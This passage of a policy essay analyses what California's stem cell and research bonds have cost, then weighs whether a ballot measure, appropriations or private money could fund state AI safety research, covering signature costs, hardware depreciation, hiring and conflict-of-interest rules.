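| Borrowed | $3 billion | $5.5 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Average yearly payment | $200 million | $260 million | $500–600 million |
| Repayment period | 30 years | About 30 years | About 20 years |
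| Total repaid | About $6 billion | About $7.8 billion | $10–12 billion |
| Repaid per dollar borrowed | $2.00 | $1.42 | $1.19–1.43 |

For Proposition 71, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2004) assumed a 30-year loan at 5.25 percent interest, so the state would repay twice what it borrowed. For Proposition 14, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2019) assumed that the state would sell the bonds over ten years and repay each batch over 15. It put the total cost at $7.8 billion, which it first presented as an average of $310 million a year for 25 years. The voter guide averaged the same total over about 30 years, which lowered the yearly figure to $260 million.

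The estimate for Proposition 38 also changed. In December 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) expected payments of about $500 million a year for 25 years, or $12.5 billion in total. By the election the office expected slightly larger payments over 20 years. The Times of San Diego puts the cost at about $12 billion, the top of the office's later range.

### What Proposition 71's bonds have cost

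By 2019, Proposition 71 was expected to cost about $4 billion including interest, instead of the $6 billion voters were told. In September of that year, the treasurer's records showed $836.6 million in interest on the bonds sold so far. CIRM expected the interest to reach roughly $1 billion once the state had sold the last $600 million of bonds, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Billion Dollar Questions and the True Cost* (2019).

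The state tended to repay these bonds over ten years instead of 30, which probably lowered the interest cost more than low rates did. Even at the original 5.25 percent, repaying $3 billion over ten years would cost only about $930 million in interest. The low rates that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which California Stem Cell Report credited for the savings, also helped because some of the bonds run much longer than ten years.

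Faster repayment meant larger yearly payments. In 2019 the state was paying $327 million a year from the General Fund for Proposition 71's bonds, above the forecast average of $200 million. By December 2025 it had repaid about $2.2 billion of the principal and still owed $770 million, with the last bonds due in 2039, according to the California Department of Finance.

The state paid some of the interest from CIRM's own bond money. Campaigners had said the bonds would cost the state nothing for the first five years, but Tansey (2004), in *Prop. 71's fine print contains surprises*, pointed out a month after the election that bond proceeds would pay the early interest. These payments used up about $70 million by the end of 2009. Proposition 14 had a similar five-year rule, and the Legislative Analyst's Office expected interest payments to take low hundreds of millions of dollars from its $5.5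 billion by the end of 2025.

Proposition 14 may also cost less than its estimate. In April 2026 the state sold bonds, partly to fund CIRM, at 4.05 percent for those due within about five years and 4.74 percent for those due in 2036, according to *State Treasurer Fiona Ma Announces Sale of $740 Million* (California State Treasurer's Office, 2026). If the state repaid the whole $5.5 billion over ten years at 4.7 percent interest, it would pay about $7 billion in total. But it has already sold some bonds with longer terms, and the rates on the rest are not yet known.

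### A worked example

Suppose a state borrows $1 billion at 4 percent interest and repays it in 20 equal yearly payments. The standard formula for each payment is:

payment = amount × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. The payment comes to $73.6 million a year, or $1.47 billion in all. In the first year, $40 million of the payment is interest, and the rest reduces the debt. In the last year, less than $3 million is interest.

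Later payments are easier to afford because prices and tax revenue rise. With inflation at 3 percent, the $73.6 million due in year 20 is worth about $41 million in today's money. Adjusted this way, the payments total $1.09 billion, so interest adds about 9 percent to the amount borrowed, compared with 47 percent before adjusting for inflation.

The table shows how the cost of borrowing $1 billion changes with the rate and the term, again with 3 percent inflation:

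| Interest rate | Term | Yearly payment | Total repaid | Total in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20 years | $67.2 million | $1.34 billion | $1.00 billion |
| 4% | 10 years | $123.3 million | $1.23 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 4% | 20 years | $73.6 million | $1.47 billion | $1.09 billion |
| 4% | 30 years | $57.8 million | $1.73 billion | $1.13 billion |
| 5% | 20 years | $80.2 million | $1.60 billion | $1.19 billion |
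| 5.25% | 30 years | $66.9 million | $2.01 billion | $1.31 billion |

The gap between the interest rate and inflation has the largest effect on what borrowing costs in today's money. When the two are equal, borrowing adds no cost. If inflation were 2 percent instead of 3, the 20-year loan at 4 percent would cost $1.20 billion.

The Legislative Analyst's Office says that a 30-year bond at 4 percent costs about 15 percent more than paying up front, after inflation, and it expects Proposition 38 to cost about 10 percent more. Critics who say that bonds double the price of research don't adjust for inflation and rely on assumptions from 2004.

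Another reasonable method, besides adjusting for inflation, is to count what a state could have earned by keeping its money instead of paying up front. If it could have earned 4 percent, borrowing at 4 percent would cost no more than paying up front.

### Bonds compared with ten yearly appropriations

A legislature could instead pay for the same research by appropriating $100 million a year for ten years. For a fair comparison, suppose the bond-funded program also spends $100 million a year, and the state sells new 20-year bonds at 4 percent each year to pay for that year's grants.

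| | Cost with appropriations | Cost with bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | $1,000 million | $405 million |
| Years 11–20 | None | $736 million |
| Years 21–29 | None | $331 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | $1,472 million |

Researchers get the same grants at the same time whether or not the state borrows. With bonds, the first year costs the budget only $7.4 million, which makes the program much easier to start. The state pays almost three quarters of the total cost after the last grant, when the governor and most of the legislators who supported the program have probably left office.

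After inflation, the bonds cost about 9 percent more than the appropriations, but they may protect a program from being cut halfway through. Whether that protection is worth the extra cost depends on how much a cut would waste. New York awarded $204 million less for stem cell research than it had planned, but the shortfall itself was not a loss to taxpayers, who kept the money. The waste came from projects that stopped before they produced anything and from trained staff who left. If unreliable funding wastes more than about 9 percent of what a state spends, borrowing is better value, provided the bonds are sold on time. Nobody seems to have measured this waste for any of the state programs.

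A state with a large surplus can avoid paying interest by setting the cash aside at the start, as Texas planned to do for its dementia institute.

### The argument over borrowing for knowledge

States normally borrow for things that last. The Legislative Analyst's Office explains that roads and schools provide services for many years, so it is reasonable for future residents to help pay for them. If a state borrowed to pay its employees' wages, future taxpayers would be paying for services they never received.

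Most research grants pay for wages and supplies, but supporters of borrowing argue that the knowledge they produce can last longer than a bridge. When California sold its first stem cell bonds in 2007, State Treasurer Bill Lockyer's office said that general obligation bonds had never before directly financed "the development of intellectual capital". Robert Klein's advocacy group, Americans for Cures, argued that bonds would spread the cost of research over 30 to 50 years and provide enough money at once to support many projects, some of which would succeed.

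Research is a riskier thing to borrow for than a bridge, which a state can inspect before it makes the final payment. Many research projects fail or become obsolete, though a treatment discovered today could help patients for generations. The benefits also spread well beyond the people who pay. A bridge in Fresno mostly serves people who live there, but a gene therapy that Californians helped to fund can treat a child in Ohio. That is a good reason for the federal government to pay for research, and it weakens the case for charging one state's future taxpayers.

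CIRM's repayment schedule doesn't fit the argument very well either. By the time the first CIRM-funded therapy was approved in March 2026, California had already repaid nearly three quarters of the Proposition 71 bonds. Taxpayers in the 2010s bore most of the cost, but most of the medical benefits, if they come, will go to later patients. Longer loans would have matched costs and benefits better but added interest.

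The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine's *Independent Auditor's Reports, Management's Discussion and Analysis, Basic Financial Statements* (2026) also records the grants as expenses rather than investments, although CIRM obtains certain rights to the resulting discoveries. This cautious accounting rule doesn't mean that the research is worthless, but it leaves CIRM's books with no asset to set against the state's research debt except unspent bond money.

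Klein also made a political argument, that patient groups competing for appropriations each want their own share, while a bond keeps them together by giving them a single yes-or-no decision. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, who had long followed CIRM, preferred "pay as you can afford to pay". He thought borrowing was expensive and committed money to one field regardless of how the science developed. Klein was probably right about how to win an election, but his argument doesn't show that stem cell research deserved the money more than other research.

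### Why CIRM's bonds are taxable

Investors usually pay no federal income tax on the interest from state bonds, so they accept a lower rate. Congress limits this exemption to stop private companies from borrowing cheaply through a state. Broadly, a bond loses the exemption if private businesses use more than 10 percent of the money and private payments or property back more than 10 percent of the debt. A separate rule covers bonds that fund loans to private borrowers.

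These limits were awkward for CIRM, which could give grants and loans to companies and expected the state to share in the revenue from inventions. Analysis Group, a consulting firm, had described the bonds as "tax-free" in its 2004 study of Proposition 71, but the state sold the first $250 million as taxable bonds, at 5.168 percent. California Stem Cell Report's *CIRM Bonds* (2007) reported the treasurer's office as saying that tax-exempt bonds would have paid about 3.55 percent. An investor who paid 31 percent tax on the interest from the taxable bonds would earn about the same from either.

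The state expected to pay $31.9 million in interest on that first sale, roughly $10 million of it because the bonds were taxable. CIRM and the treasurer asked the Internal Revenue Service for an opinion that might allow tax-exempt bonds, but the state was still selling taxable ones for CIRM in 2026.

Some estimates in 2007 put the extra cost of taxable bonds at close to $1 billion over the whole program. Those estimates were far too high, because CIRM later expected the entire interest bill to be about $1 billion. The campaign had also misled voters, which was a more serious problem. According to California Stem Cell Report, the journalist Bernadette Tansey found that Klein had known the bonds would probably have to be taxable but had not told voters.

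Taxable bonds carry a higher interest rate, but they let CIRM fund companies without keeping the companies' share of the money and the repayments within federal limits. That freedom may be worth the extra interest for a program meant to turn discoveries into products.

### Who pays when the budget is short

Proposition 71 protects lenders as well as CIRM. Under *Section 125291.55* of the California Health and Safety Code (2011), the General Fund automatically covers the yearly payments on the proposition's bonds, so legislators have to find savings elsewhere when revenue falls.

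Suppose a state spends $100 billion, including $7 billion of debt service, and has to cut spending by $10 billion. It can't cut debt service, so it must cut the other $93 billion by 10.8 percent instead of 10 percent. If voters have protected other programs too, the remaining ones face even larger cuts.

California came close to this situation after the 2008 financial crisis. Debt payments rose to about 6.7 percent of the General Fund budget, and officials expected them to reach as much as 10 percent by 2014–15, according to California Healthline's *California's Climbing Debt Ratio Could Spur Deeper Health Cuts*. The share rose partly because revenue fell and partly because voters had approved bonds for hospitals, stem cell research and other projects.

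In May 2012 Governor Jerry Brown announced sweeping cuts to close a $15.7 billion deficit. CIRM's spokesman said none would affect the institute, which had a $225 million line of credit from the state. By then the interest and principal on CIRM's bonds cost more than $200,000 a day. Brown was also reducing bond sales to limit interest costs, so CIRM's protection from budget cuts still depended partly on him.

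CIRM's bonds cost $327 million in 2019, only about 5 percent of the state's debt payments. The state's total debt service now takes about 3 percent of General Fund revenue, below the historical average of about 4 percent, and Proposition 38 will add roughly a quarter of a percentage point. California can afford these bonds, but if it protected every worthwhile program with bond funding, it would have very little left to cut in a recession.

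### Royalties and the promise of repayment

Backers of Proposition 71 commissioned a study in 2004 that predicted royalties of up to $1.1 billion for the state. The first payment, $190,345.87, came in 2018 from City of Hope, a cancer center near Los Angeles that had received $5.2 million for brain cancer research, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *'Less Than a Drop in the Bucket'* (2018). By early 2022, royalties totaled $557,292.

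Stanford then paid $15.6 million, as Capitol Weekly's *State stem cell agency's first royalties* reported. The money came from the drug maker Gilead's $4.7 billion purchase of Forty Seven, a company developing a blood cancer drug. CIRM had supported the work with $15 million directly and $30 million indirectly, so the state recovered about a third of its money. The payment did not depend on the drug reaching patients. The week CIRM announced the payment, the Food and Drug Administration partly halted five of the drug's trials over safety concerns.

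By 2020, the sale of Forty Seven had earned Stanford $67 million and its researcher Irv Weissman $191 million. Jeff Sheehy, then a member of CIRM's board, complained that the state could not own shares in companies as private investors can. He called it "fiduciary malpractice" to leave that rule unchanged in Proposition 14 while borrowing to pay for research. The state might have earned far more from shares in Forty Seven, but it would also have owned shares in many companies that failed. Owning shares might also have tempted state officials to favor those companies when awarding later grants.

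CIRM's formula also limits the state's share of licensing revenue. Under title 17, section 100408 of the California Code of Regulations, the state gets up to 25 percent of a grantee's net licensing revenue above a threshold, in proportion to CIRM's share of the funding. If CIRM paid $5 million toward an invention that cost $20 million, the state would receive a quarter of 25 percent, or 6.25 percent of that revenue. A larger share might bring in more money but make companies less willing to license the invention.

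None of the royalties now go toward repaying the bonds. Proposition 14 reserves them for patients who can't afford treatments that CIRM helped develop. In June 2024 the fund held $16.8 million, including investment earnings, which is about 0.4 percent of the roughly $4 billion that Proposition 71 will cost. The fund received no new royalties that year, according to CIRM, and had not yet paid for any patient's treatment.

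Texas has done no better at earning royalties. CPRIT's royalty account had grown only slightly by the end of November 2025, to $8.7 million, or about 0.2 percent of the grants the institute had awarded.

Royalties could still grow, because drugs take many years to develop and a single success can bring in more than all the others combined. Proposition 38 sends the state's 10 percent share to the General Fund until it has covered the bonds and their interest, and only then to more research, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. But at the measure's normal minimum royalty, even a drug that sold as well as Keytruda did in 2025 would take about 35 years to bring in $11 billion, the midpoint of the estimated cost, and its patents would expire long before then.

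## Whether a ballot measure could fund state AI safety research

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable and controllable, and to test whether they are. Nobody appears to have filed a state ballot measure to fund it. Californians filed five AI initiatives for the November 2026 election, but all proposed rules for companies or schools, and none reached the ballot. In October 2026, the only initiative the California Secretary of State listed as eligible for November 2028 was about home loans for University of California staff.

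California law would allow a bond for AI safety research much like the one for stem cells. It would be harder than it was for stem cell research to pay for the campaign, to win over voters without patients' help, and to spend borrowed money well in a field that changes quickly.

### What states pay for now

State AI programs mostly buy computing power for universities. New York's 2024 budget created Empire AI, a consortium that shares a computing center at the University at Buffalo. Central New York Business Journal's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium* put the state's investment at $275 million. A year later the consortium received another $165 million. Mary Scott Nabers' *New York boosts AI research with $165M funding package* (2025) lists $90 million from the governor's budget, $25 million from the State University of New York (SUNY) and $50 million in matching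 funds from three new members. By August 2026 Empire AI had ten member institutions and more than $500 million in public and private funding, according to SUNY.

New York does not appear to reserve any of this money for AI safety. The fields it has announced include climate change, drug discovery, education, food insecurity and cybersecurity. Safety researchers at member universities can presumably use the computers, but they have to compete with other users. Empire AI also depends on the state budget, as New York's stem cell program did until legislators ended it in 2021.

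California has a plan for a state computing platform, CalCompute, to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", preferably within the University of California. The plan takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, according to California Compute, a website about the project. A 14-member consortium is designing the platform. Under the statute, reprinted by CounselStack, the consortium must report by January 1, 2027, on the estimated cost and recommended sources of funding.

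Cheap computing would help safety researchers, especially those who want to train or test large models outside a company. But it wouldn't cover their salaries, and no state appears to run an institute that pays researchers specifically to work on AI safety.

### Whether SB 895 would cover AI safety

The $7.5 billion science bond that Californians will vote on in March 2028 could pay for some AI safety research. In June 2026, when the bond was still $12 billion, the California Assembly Committee on Health's *California Science and Health Research Bond Act* (2026) summarized the bill as covering research in many fields, "including, but not limited to", "emerging technologies". The signed version would also support emerging technologies, according to the University of California, Irvine. AI safety research would almost certainly qualify.

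Even if AI safety research qualified for the bond money, it might not receive any. The foundation must give priority to research that lost federal funding, and its council will choose among many other fields. Only one item on the June list mentioned safety research by name, and it concerned drugs, medical devices, food and cosmetics. The June version reserved council seats for a patient advocate, a health care provider and a climate or environmental advocate, but none specifically for a computer scientist. If AI safety received 1 percent of the roughly $6.3 billion left after buildings and administration, it would get about $63 million.

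The Cal-ARPA program, which would have at least $750 million for ambitious projects, may be AI safety researchers' best opportunity for state funding. They would have to persuade the new council to make their field a priority, which should cost much less than running an election campaign. But they can't do so until the council exists, and it will exist only if voters approve the bond.

### The AI measures filed for 2026

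The five initiatives came from four sponsors. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the original versions, and the California Secretary of State records what happened to the three that circulated longest.

| Sponsor | Main proposal | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Steyer, head of the children's group Common Sense Media | Ban some chatbots for children, and smartphones at school | Failed July 7 |
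| OpenAI, joined by Common Sense Media in January | Age checks, parental controls and safety audits for chatbots | Failed August 21 |
| Poornima Ramarao and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | A state board to oversee AI developers that began as charities | Failed August 14 |
| Alexander Oldham | A commission to regulate the largest AI companies | Withdrawn February 26 |
| Alexander Oldham | A commission to hold AI companies to their public-benefit promises | Withdrawn February 26 |

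Oldham's first measure came closest to a funding proposal, because it would have created a "California AI Safety Fund". But the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) says the fund could pay only for running the new commission. Companies would have paid registration fees, penalties and a yearly charge of up to 0.5 percent of their revenue from California. Steyer's original measure also included a children's AI safety fund for state oversight, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025).

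Oldham had no experience of political campaigns and wrote the measures with legal help from chatbots. SFist's *East Bay man scraps ballot measures due to pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told Politico OpenAI had pressured him into dropping them after it emerged that his stepbrother was a senior employee of its rival Anthropic. If accurate, Oldham's account suggests that even an amateur's AI measure can attract a company's attention before it has many signatures.

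Steyer and OpenAI got further through the legislature than with their ballot measure. When they merged their campaigns in January, Steyer promised to "pursue every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot", according to Common Sense Media. The joint measure failed in August, but on September 10 Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. It is known as Adam's Law, after a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 following conversations with ChatGPT. The law limits how long children can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

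Campaigners for research money could use the same tactic. California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative until it formally qualifies, so they can offer to drop it in return for a law or an appropriation. The offer can work only if legislators believe the sponsors can pay for the signatures.

### Getting a $1 billion measure onto the ballot

Suppose a group wants voters to approve $1 billion in bonds for ten years of AI safety research, or about $100 million a year. According to the Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?*, the group must file the text with the attorney general, who writes a title and summary, and the group then has 180 days to collect signatures. The earliest realistic election is November 2028.

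The group would have to decide whether to write its institute into the constitution, as Robert Klein did for CIRM. The table uses the 2026 signature requirements and Ballotpedia's average cost for 2024 initiatives, $15.08 per required signature.

| | Statute only | With a constitutional amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures required | 546,651 | 874,641 |
| Estimated cost of collecting them | $8.2 million | $13.2 million |
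| Who could change it later | Voters, or legislators if the text lets them | Voters only, for the amendment |

A statute would probably be enough, since it can authorize the bonds and appropriate the proceeds. A constitutional amendment would cost about $5 million more and make mistakes harder to fix.

These requirements apply only until the next election for governor, as the California Association of Realtors' *Ballot Basics* explains, so the state will recalculate them from the November 2026 vote. If 12 million people voted for governor, a statute would need 600,000 signatures. Campaigns also have to collect extra signatures, because county officials first check a random sample, and a measure qualifies without a full count only if the sample projects more than 110 percent of the required number.

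From 2010 to 2024, an average of 11.8 percent of the initiatives filed in California qualified for the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California 2026 ballot propositions*. Many of the sponsors had no serious funding, so a group with $8 million would have much better odds.

The election campaign would cost more than the petition. Supporters of CIRM's renewal raised $19.7 million in 2020, and supporters of the immunology bond raised at least $58 million in 2026. Much of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the bond. A $30 million campaign would equal 3 percent of a $1 billion bond, compared with about 0.4 percent of the $8.4 billion immunology bond.

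The group could instead ask legislators to refer a bond to the ballot, which requires no signatures but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. That looked difficult in 2026. Zinshteyn (2026), in *Newsom’s final budget sends more than a billion dollars*, reported that lawmakers had given public universities hundreds of millions of dollars in new spending that summer while rejecting bonds that would have given them billions more. Lawmakers later passed SB 895, but only after cutting it by two thirds and moving it to 2028.

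The March 2028 vote on SB 895 creates an awkward schedule for any research bond aimed at the November 2028 ballot. In 2026 the state advised campaigns to submit signatures by mid-April if they were relying on a random sample to verify them. On a similar timetable, a campaign aiming for November 2028 would have paid for most of its signatures before learning whether voters had approved SB 895. If SB 895 passed, opponents could argue that California already had a fund for emerging technologies. If it failed, a second research bond eight months later would look unlikely to pass.

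### Sponsors, opponents and voters

Every successful research initiative in California has had a rich and determined sponsor, such as Klein for stem cells and Gary Michelson for immunology. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity had no such backer. It used its website to ask "Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Vitalik Buterin, Jeff Bezos" and other wealthy people for money, but its measure failed for lack of signatures.

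The University of California and the union behind SB 895 have more political experience. They would gain from a new source of grants, but they are unlikely to work on a competing measure before March 2028, and most of their researchers don't study AI.

An AI company could pay for the whole campaign, but its support would also be a liability. When OpenAI joined Steyer's campaign, two technology policy groups warned lawmakers that the joint measure would exempt companies from existing consumer protections, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. A company that wrote a research measure could define "safety" so that the money went to problems it already wanted solved. The wording of the immunology measure similarly favored its sponsor, whose institute was the only one known to meet the criteria.

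Companies would have little reason to fight a measure that only paid for university grants. They would have more reason if it taxed them, gave officials access to their models or set up an institute to test their products and publish the results. They could also afford to fight. According to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) that opposed state AI laws. OpenAI has since turned to negotiating state laws instead of trying to stop them, but it changed its strategy within a year and could change it again.

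California's research bonds have never faced well-funded opposition. CIRM's renewal passed so narrowly in 2020 that even a modest opposing ad campaign might have defeated it, and an AI safety bond could face a much larger campaign.

An AI safety measure would also have no patients to campaign for it, which may matter just as much. Medical measures had the support of people who could describe what a disease had done to their families, and of charities that already had members, mailing lists and public trust. Most of the harm that AI safety researchers hope to prevent has not happened yet, and if they succeed, nobody will be able to identify the people they saved.

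Bereaved parents are the nearest equivalent. Adam's Law is named after a teenager, and Ramarao, who filed the measure on nonprofit developers, is the mother of a former OpenAI employee who died in 2024. Parents could be persuasive advocates for research on chatbots and children's mental health, and a broad measure could reasonably include it. But if the campaign focused mostly on children and most of the grants went to work on controlling advanced AI, voters could fairly complain that they had been misled, as they did when stem cell research failed to bring quick cures.

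A poll showing that people worry about AI would not show whether they support borrowing for research on it, since they may prefer strict laws or think the companies should pay. New Jersey's stem cell bond led by 21 points in one poll and then lost by six. Sponsors would need to ask about the actual proposal, including the $1 billion and its cost to the state budget, and then ask again after presenting the opponents' best arguments.

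### Computers that wear out before the debt

AI research needs many specialized chips, which soon become uncompetitive as newer ones come out. New York approved $40 million for Empire AI's second computer within about two years of creating the consortium, and the computer was fully running by August 2026.

This fits badly with long bonds. Suppose the state borrows $200 million at 4 percent to buy chips that remain useful for five years.

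| | 20-year bond | 5-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | $14.7 million | $44.9 million |
| Total repaid | $294 million | $225 million |
| Still owed when the chips are obsolete | $164 million | Nothing |

With the longer bond, taxpayers would still owe 82 percent of the price of equipment that nobody wanted to use. The short bond avoids this but takes three times as much from the budget each year, which makes borrowing much less attractive politically. California repaid many of its first stem cell bonds over about ten years, so shorter terms are practical. A measure could limit terms to ten years for grants and five for equipment, since officials may otherwise choose longer bonds for their smaller yearly payments. The Senate Appropriations Committee assumed a 30-year term at 4.25 percent for SB 895, which would make a $1 billion bond cost about $60 million a year and $1.79 billion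 in total.

Renting computing power is usually better than owning it. Researchers could spend part of each grant with whichever supplier was cheapest that year, and the state would sell only enough bonds to cover the next year or two. If prices fell, later grants would buy more computing power. The state would also avoid building a data center when many communities oppose them. Ballotpedia counted at least eight local measures on data centers for the 2026 ballot, along with statewide initiatives in Ohio and Massachusetts.

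Renting computing capacity has a drawback for safety research, because some of the largest suppliers also develop AI. A laboratory that tests a company's models on that company's computers could lose access or reveal its methods. The institute could use a small amount of publicly owned capacity for sensitive tests and rent the rest. CalCompute might provide the public capacity if legislators fund it, since its statute calls for a platform that the state fully owns and hosts.

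### Hiring people whom AI companies also want

AI companies can offer researchers high salaries, shares and far more computing power than a university has, and a state-funded institute can't outbid them. If each researcher cost $400,000 a year, including support and computing, $97 million in grants would pay for about 240 people. If the institute matched offers worth $1.5 million, the same money would pay for about 65.

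A state AI safety institute would do better to fund work that companies have little reason to do, such as independent checks of their safety claims. It should also support early-career researchers who might otherwise leave the field. Doctoral fellowships and grants for new laboratories cost much less than hiring senior staff from industry. They also avoid the problem with some Texas recruitment grants, which may have moved famous scientists without adding much research.

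Paying the institute's own staff is a harder problem, because they would have to judge technical proposals and negotiate with companies. CIRM's exemption from civil service pay rules is a useful precedent. Texas banned private donations to raise salaries at its cancer institute after the 2012 scandal, and such donations would be a bigger problem in AI, since many likely donors made their money from the companies the research would examine.

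### Conflicts of interest that cross state lines

California and Texas found independent reviewers by recruiting them from outside the state. A cancer scientist in Boston does not compete for Texas grants or work for a Texas university. Out-of-state reviewers would also help with rivalry between universities in AI, but much less with ties to companies. An AI researcher in Boston might still own shares in an AI company, depend on it for free computing or hope to work there.

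SB 895's rules would miss many of these ties. In the June version, reviewers could not have a "collaborative or commercial relationship" with an applicant. A reviewer who owned shares in an AI company could still judge a university's proposal to look for dangerous flaws in that company's models, because the applicant would be the university. An AI safety measure would need to treat the maker of any system under study as an interested party.

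The measure on nonprofit AI developers shows how hard it is to list suitable overseers. According to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*, the measure's board of seven to nine members would have included a Nobel laureate, two tenured professors and up to two former employees of a regulated organization. Former employees know how companies work and may be willing to criticize them, but they may still own shares or bear a grudge.

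A strict ban on every tie to the industry would exclude too many of the people who understand it. A workable compromise would separate the jobs:

- **The board** would set the budget and strategy. Its members could not own shares in AI companies or work for an institution that applies for grants.
- **Reviewers** would score applications. Most would come from other states or countries, and some from neighboring fields such as computer security, statistics and aviation safety. They would disclose company ties from the past few years to the state's auditors.
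- **Company experts** could answer technical questions in writing but would not score or vote.

The institute's managers should also have to wait a year or two before joining a company that their grants affected. Soon after leaving in 2014, CIRM's president joined the board of a company that CIRM had funded, and AI companies hire far more actively than stem cell companies do.

Even this arrangement would leave some bias. Reviewers from neighboring fields may prefer familiar problems, and researchers who think advanced AI could be catastrophic disagree with those who care more about present harms. The board could give each kind of work its own budget. Reviewers would then compare similar proposals, and the board would decide openly how to divide the money.

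Some AI safety findings may also need to be kept secret for a time, a problem stem cell research rarely had. A grant holder might discover how to bypass a widely used model's safeguards, and publishing the method at once could help criminals. Yet the June version of SB 895 required "open scientific exchange", and existing California law requires free public access to papers from state-funded research. That version of the bill also allowed closed meetings on matters thought to pose a security risk to Californians. An AI safety measure should allow closed reviews and short publication delays, while keeping the vote on each award public. The board would need an outside check on these delays, or companies could use them to hide embarrassing results.

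### A field that may change before the first award

CIRM approved its first research grants 27 months after the election, even with loans to help it through the lawsuits. At the same pace, a measure passed in November 2028 would produce its first research grants in February 2031, more than three years after its sponsors had settled the text. By then, the models that worried people when they signed the petition would be obsolete, and companies might have solved some of the research problems or made them irrelevant.

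A faster start would help, so the measure could provide a loan for the first year's grants and let an existing university or foundation run the first competition while officials appoint the board. The measure could also offer small grants of one or two years, with longer ones for a few laboratories. Lawsuits could still delay the bond sales.

The wording of the purpose matters even more. A measure that reserved half of its money for a particular technique could commit the institute to that technique until 2038. California requires a bond act to have a single purpose, but "research on the safety, reliability and control of advanced AI systems" would give the board wide discretion over what to fund. Topics and methods would belong in a strategy that the board revised every year or two.

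Legislators would also need a way to correct the measure. Critics of the OpenAI-backed initiative objected that amending it would require a two-thirds vote of the legislature. John Bennett, who directs one of the critics' groups, told KQED that lawmakers couldn't "just come back and change this in a year or two" if new dangers appeared. Steyer's original version would have allowed amendments with a simple majority and the governor's signature.

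Easier amendments weaken the protection that a ballot measure is supposed to provide. The best compromise is probably to let a simple majority change the scope, the review process and the conflict rules, but allow only voters to divert the bond money. After four or five years, an outside panel could assess the program, and the board would have to respond to the panel's findings before the state sold more bonds. If the research had become pointless, the finance committee could stop selling bonds and save taxpayers the rest of the $1 billion.

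### Threats a state measure cannot remove

Federal law could limit the research even if the state fund were protected. Forlini reported that in 2025 some Republicans in Congress and the Trump White House tried to impose a moratorium on state AI regulation. A program that only gave grants would probably survive such a law because it would not regulate anyone. A clause that forced companies to open their models to state-funded researchers would be much more vulnerable. Without that clause, researchers would depend on voluntary agreements, and a company could refuse to let them examine its most capable systems.

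Federal officials could also cut other grants to the same universities, as they did in 2025, or make it harder for foreign researchers to enter the country. An extra $100 million a year would help, but it could not replace the billions of dollars in federal research grants that the University of California receives each year.

Funding research doesn't oblige anyone to use the results. If state-funded researchers found a better way to test AI models, companies based elsewhere could ignore it, and companies in California could argue that it was too slow. California has an advantage because most of the industry's largest companies are based there (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). State legislators could require companies to use a good test, but that requirement would face the same federal opposition as any other state AI law.

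### The case for appropriations or private money

Legislators could fund AI safety research much sooner than voters could. They must pass a budget by June 15, 2027, so grants could begin in the fiscal year that starts in July, before the November 2028 election. The state would pay no interest, nobody would have to raise $30 million for a campaign, and legislators could change the program as soon as they saw problems.

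The sums are not large for California. The Legislative Analyst's Office put the state's 2026–27 spending on the University of California at $5.58 billion, an increase of $681 million. The budget also funds small projects, including $1 million for an institute on law, neuroscience and education. An AI safety program of $15 million a year would equal about 0.3 percent of the university's state funding, and the full $100 million a year would equal less than 2 percent. The $15 million program would be slightly larger than Maryland's stem cell program was for much of its history.

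Legislators can withdraw appropriations. The same budget removed $90 million of one-time money from the year before, and New York's legislature quickly ended the state's stem cell program. AI safety research also carries a political risk that stem cell research did not, because it may embarrass some of the state's richest companies. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the talks on Adam's Law, and they could also lobby against a budget item for an institute that had criticized their products. This risk is the best argument for giving such an institute money that legislators can't take away.

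A charge on AI companies would avoid both debt and yearly appropriations. At the 0.5 percent rate in Oldham's measure, raising $100 million a year would require $20 billion in California revenue. The income would grow with the industry, and the people who profit from AI would pay for research into its safety. But the companies would have much more reason to oppose a tax than a bond. A 2026 initiative to tax billionaires drew an expensive opposition campaign before it qualified, and its opponents included technology leaders and Newsom (Austin 2026, *California billionaire tax proposal has enough support*).

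Private donors can move fastest. A donor willing to spend $30 million on a campaign could instead start paying researchers next month and change course without anyone's approval. A ballot measure still looks attractive because, with a one-in-three chance of winning $1 billion, it would provide an expected $333 million for research, about 11 times the cost of the campaign. Taxpayers would provide that money, though, so a good deal for the donor's cause is not necessarily a good use of public funds. Donors with shares in AI companies also can't offer the independence that a public institute could.

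For now, the case for starting with appropriations is stronger than the case for a ballot measure. Nobody yet knows whether a state can recruit enough good AI safety researchers, get useful access to models or find reviewers without company ties. A three-year program at $15 million a year would cost $45 million and resolve much of that uncertainty. If the program worked and legislators then tried to close it under pressure from companies, its supporters would have a much stronger case for a ballot measure than they have today.
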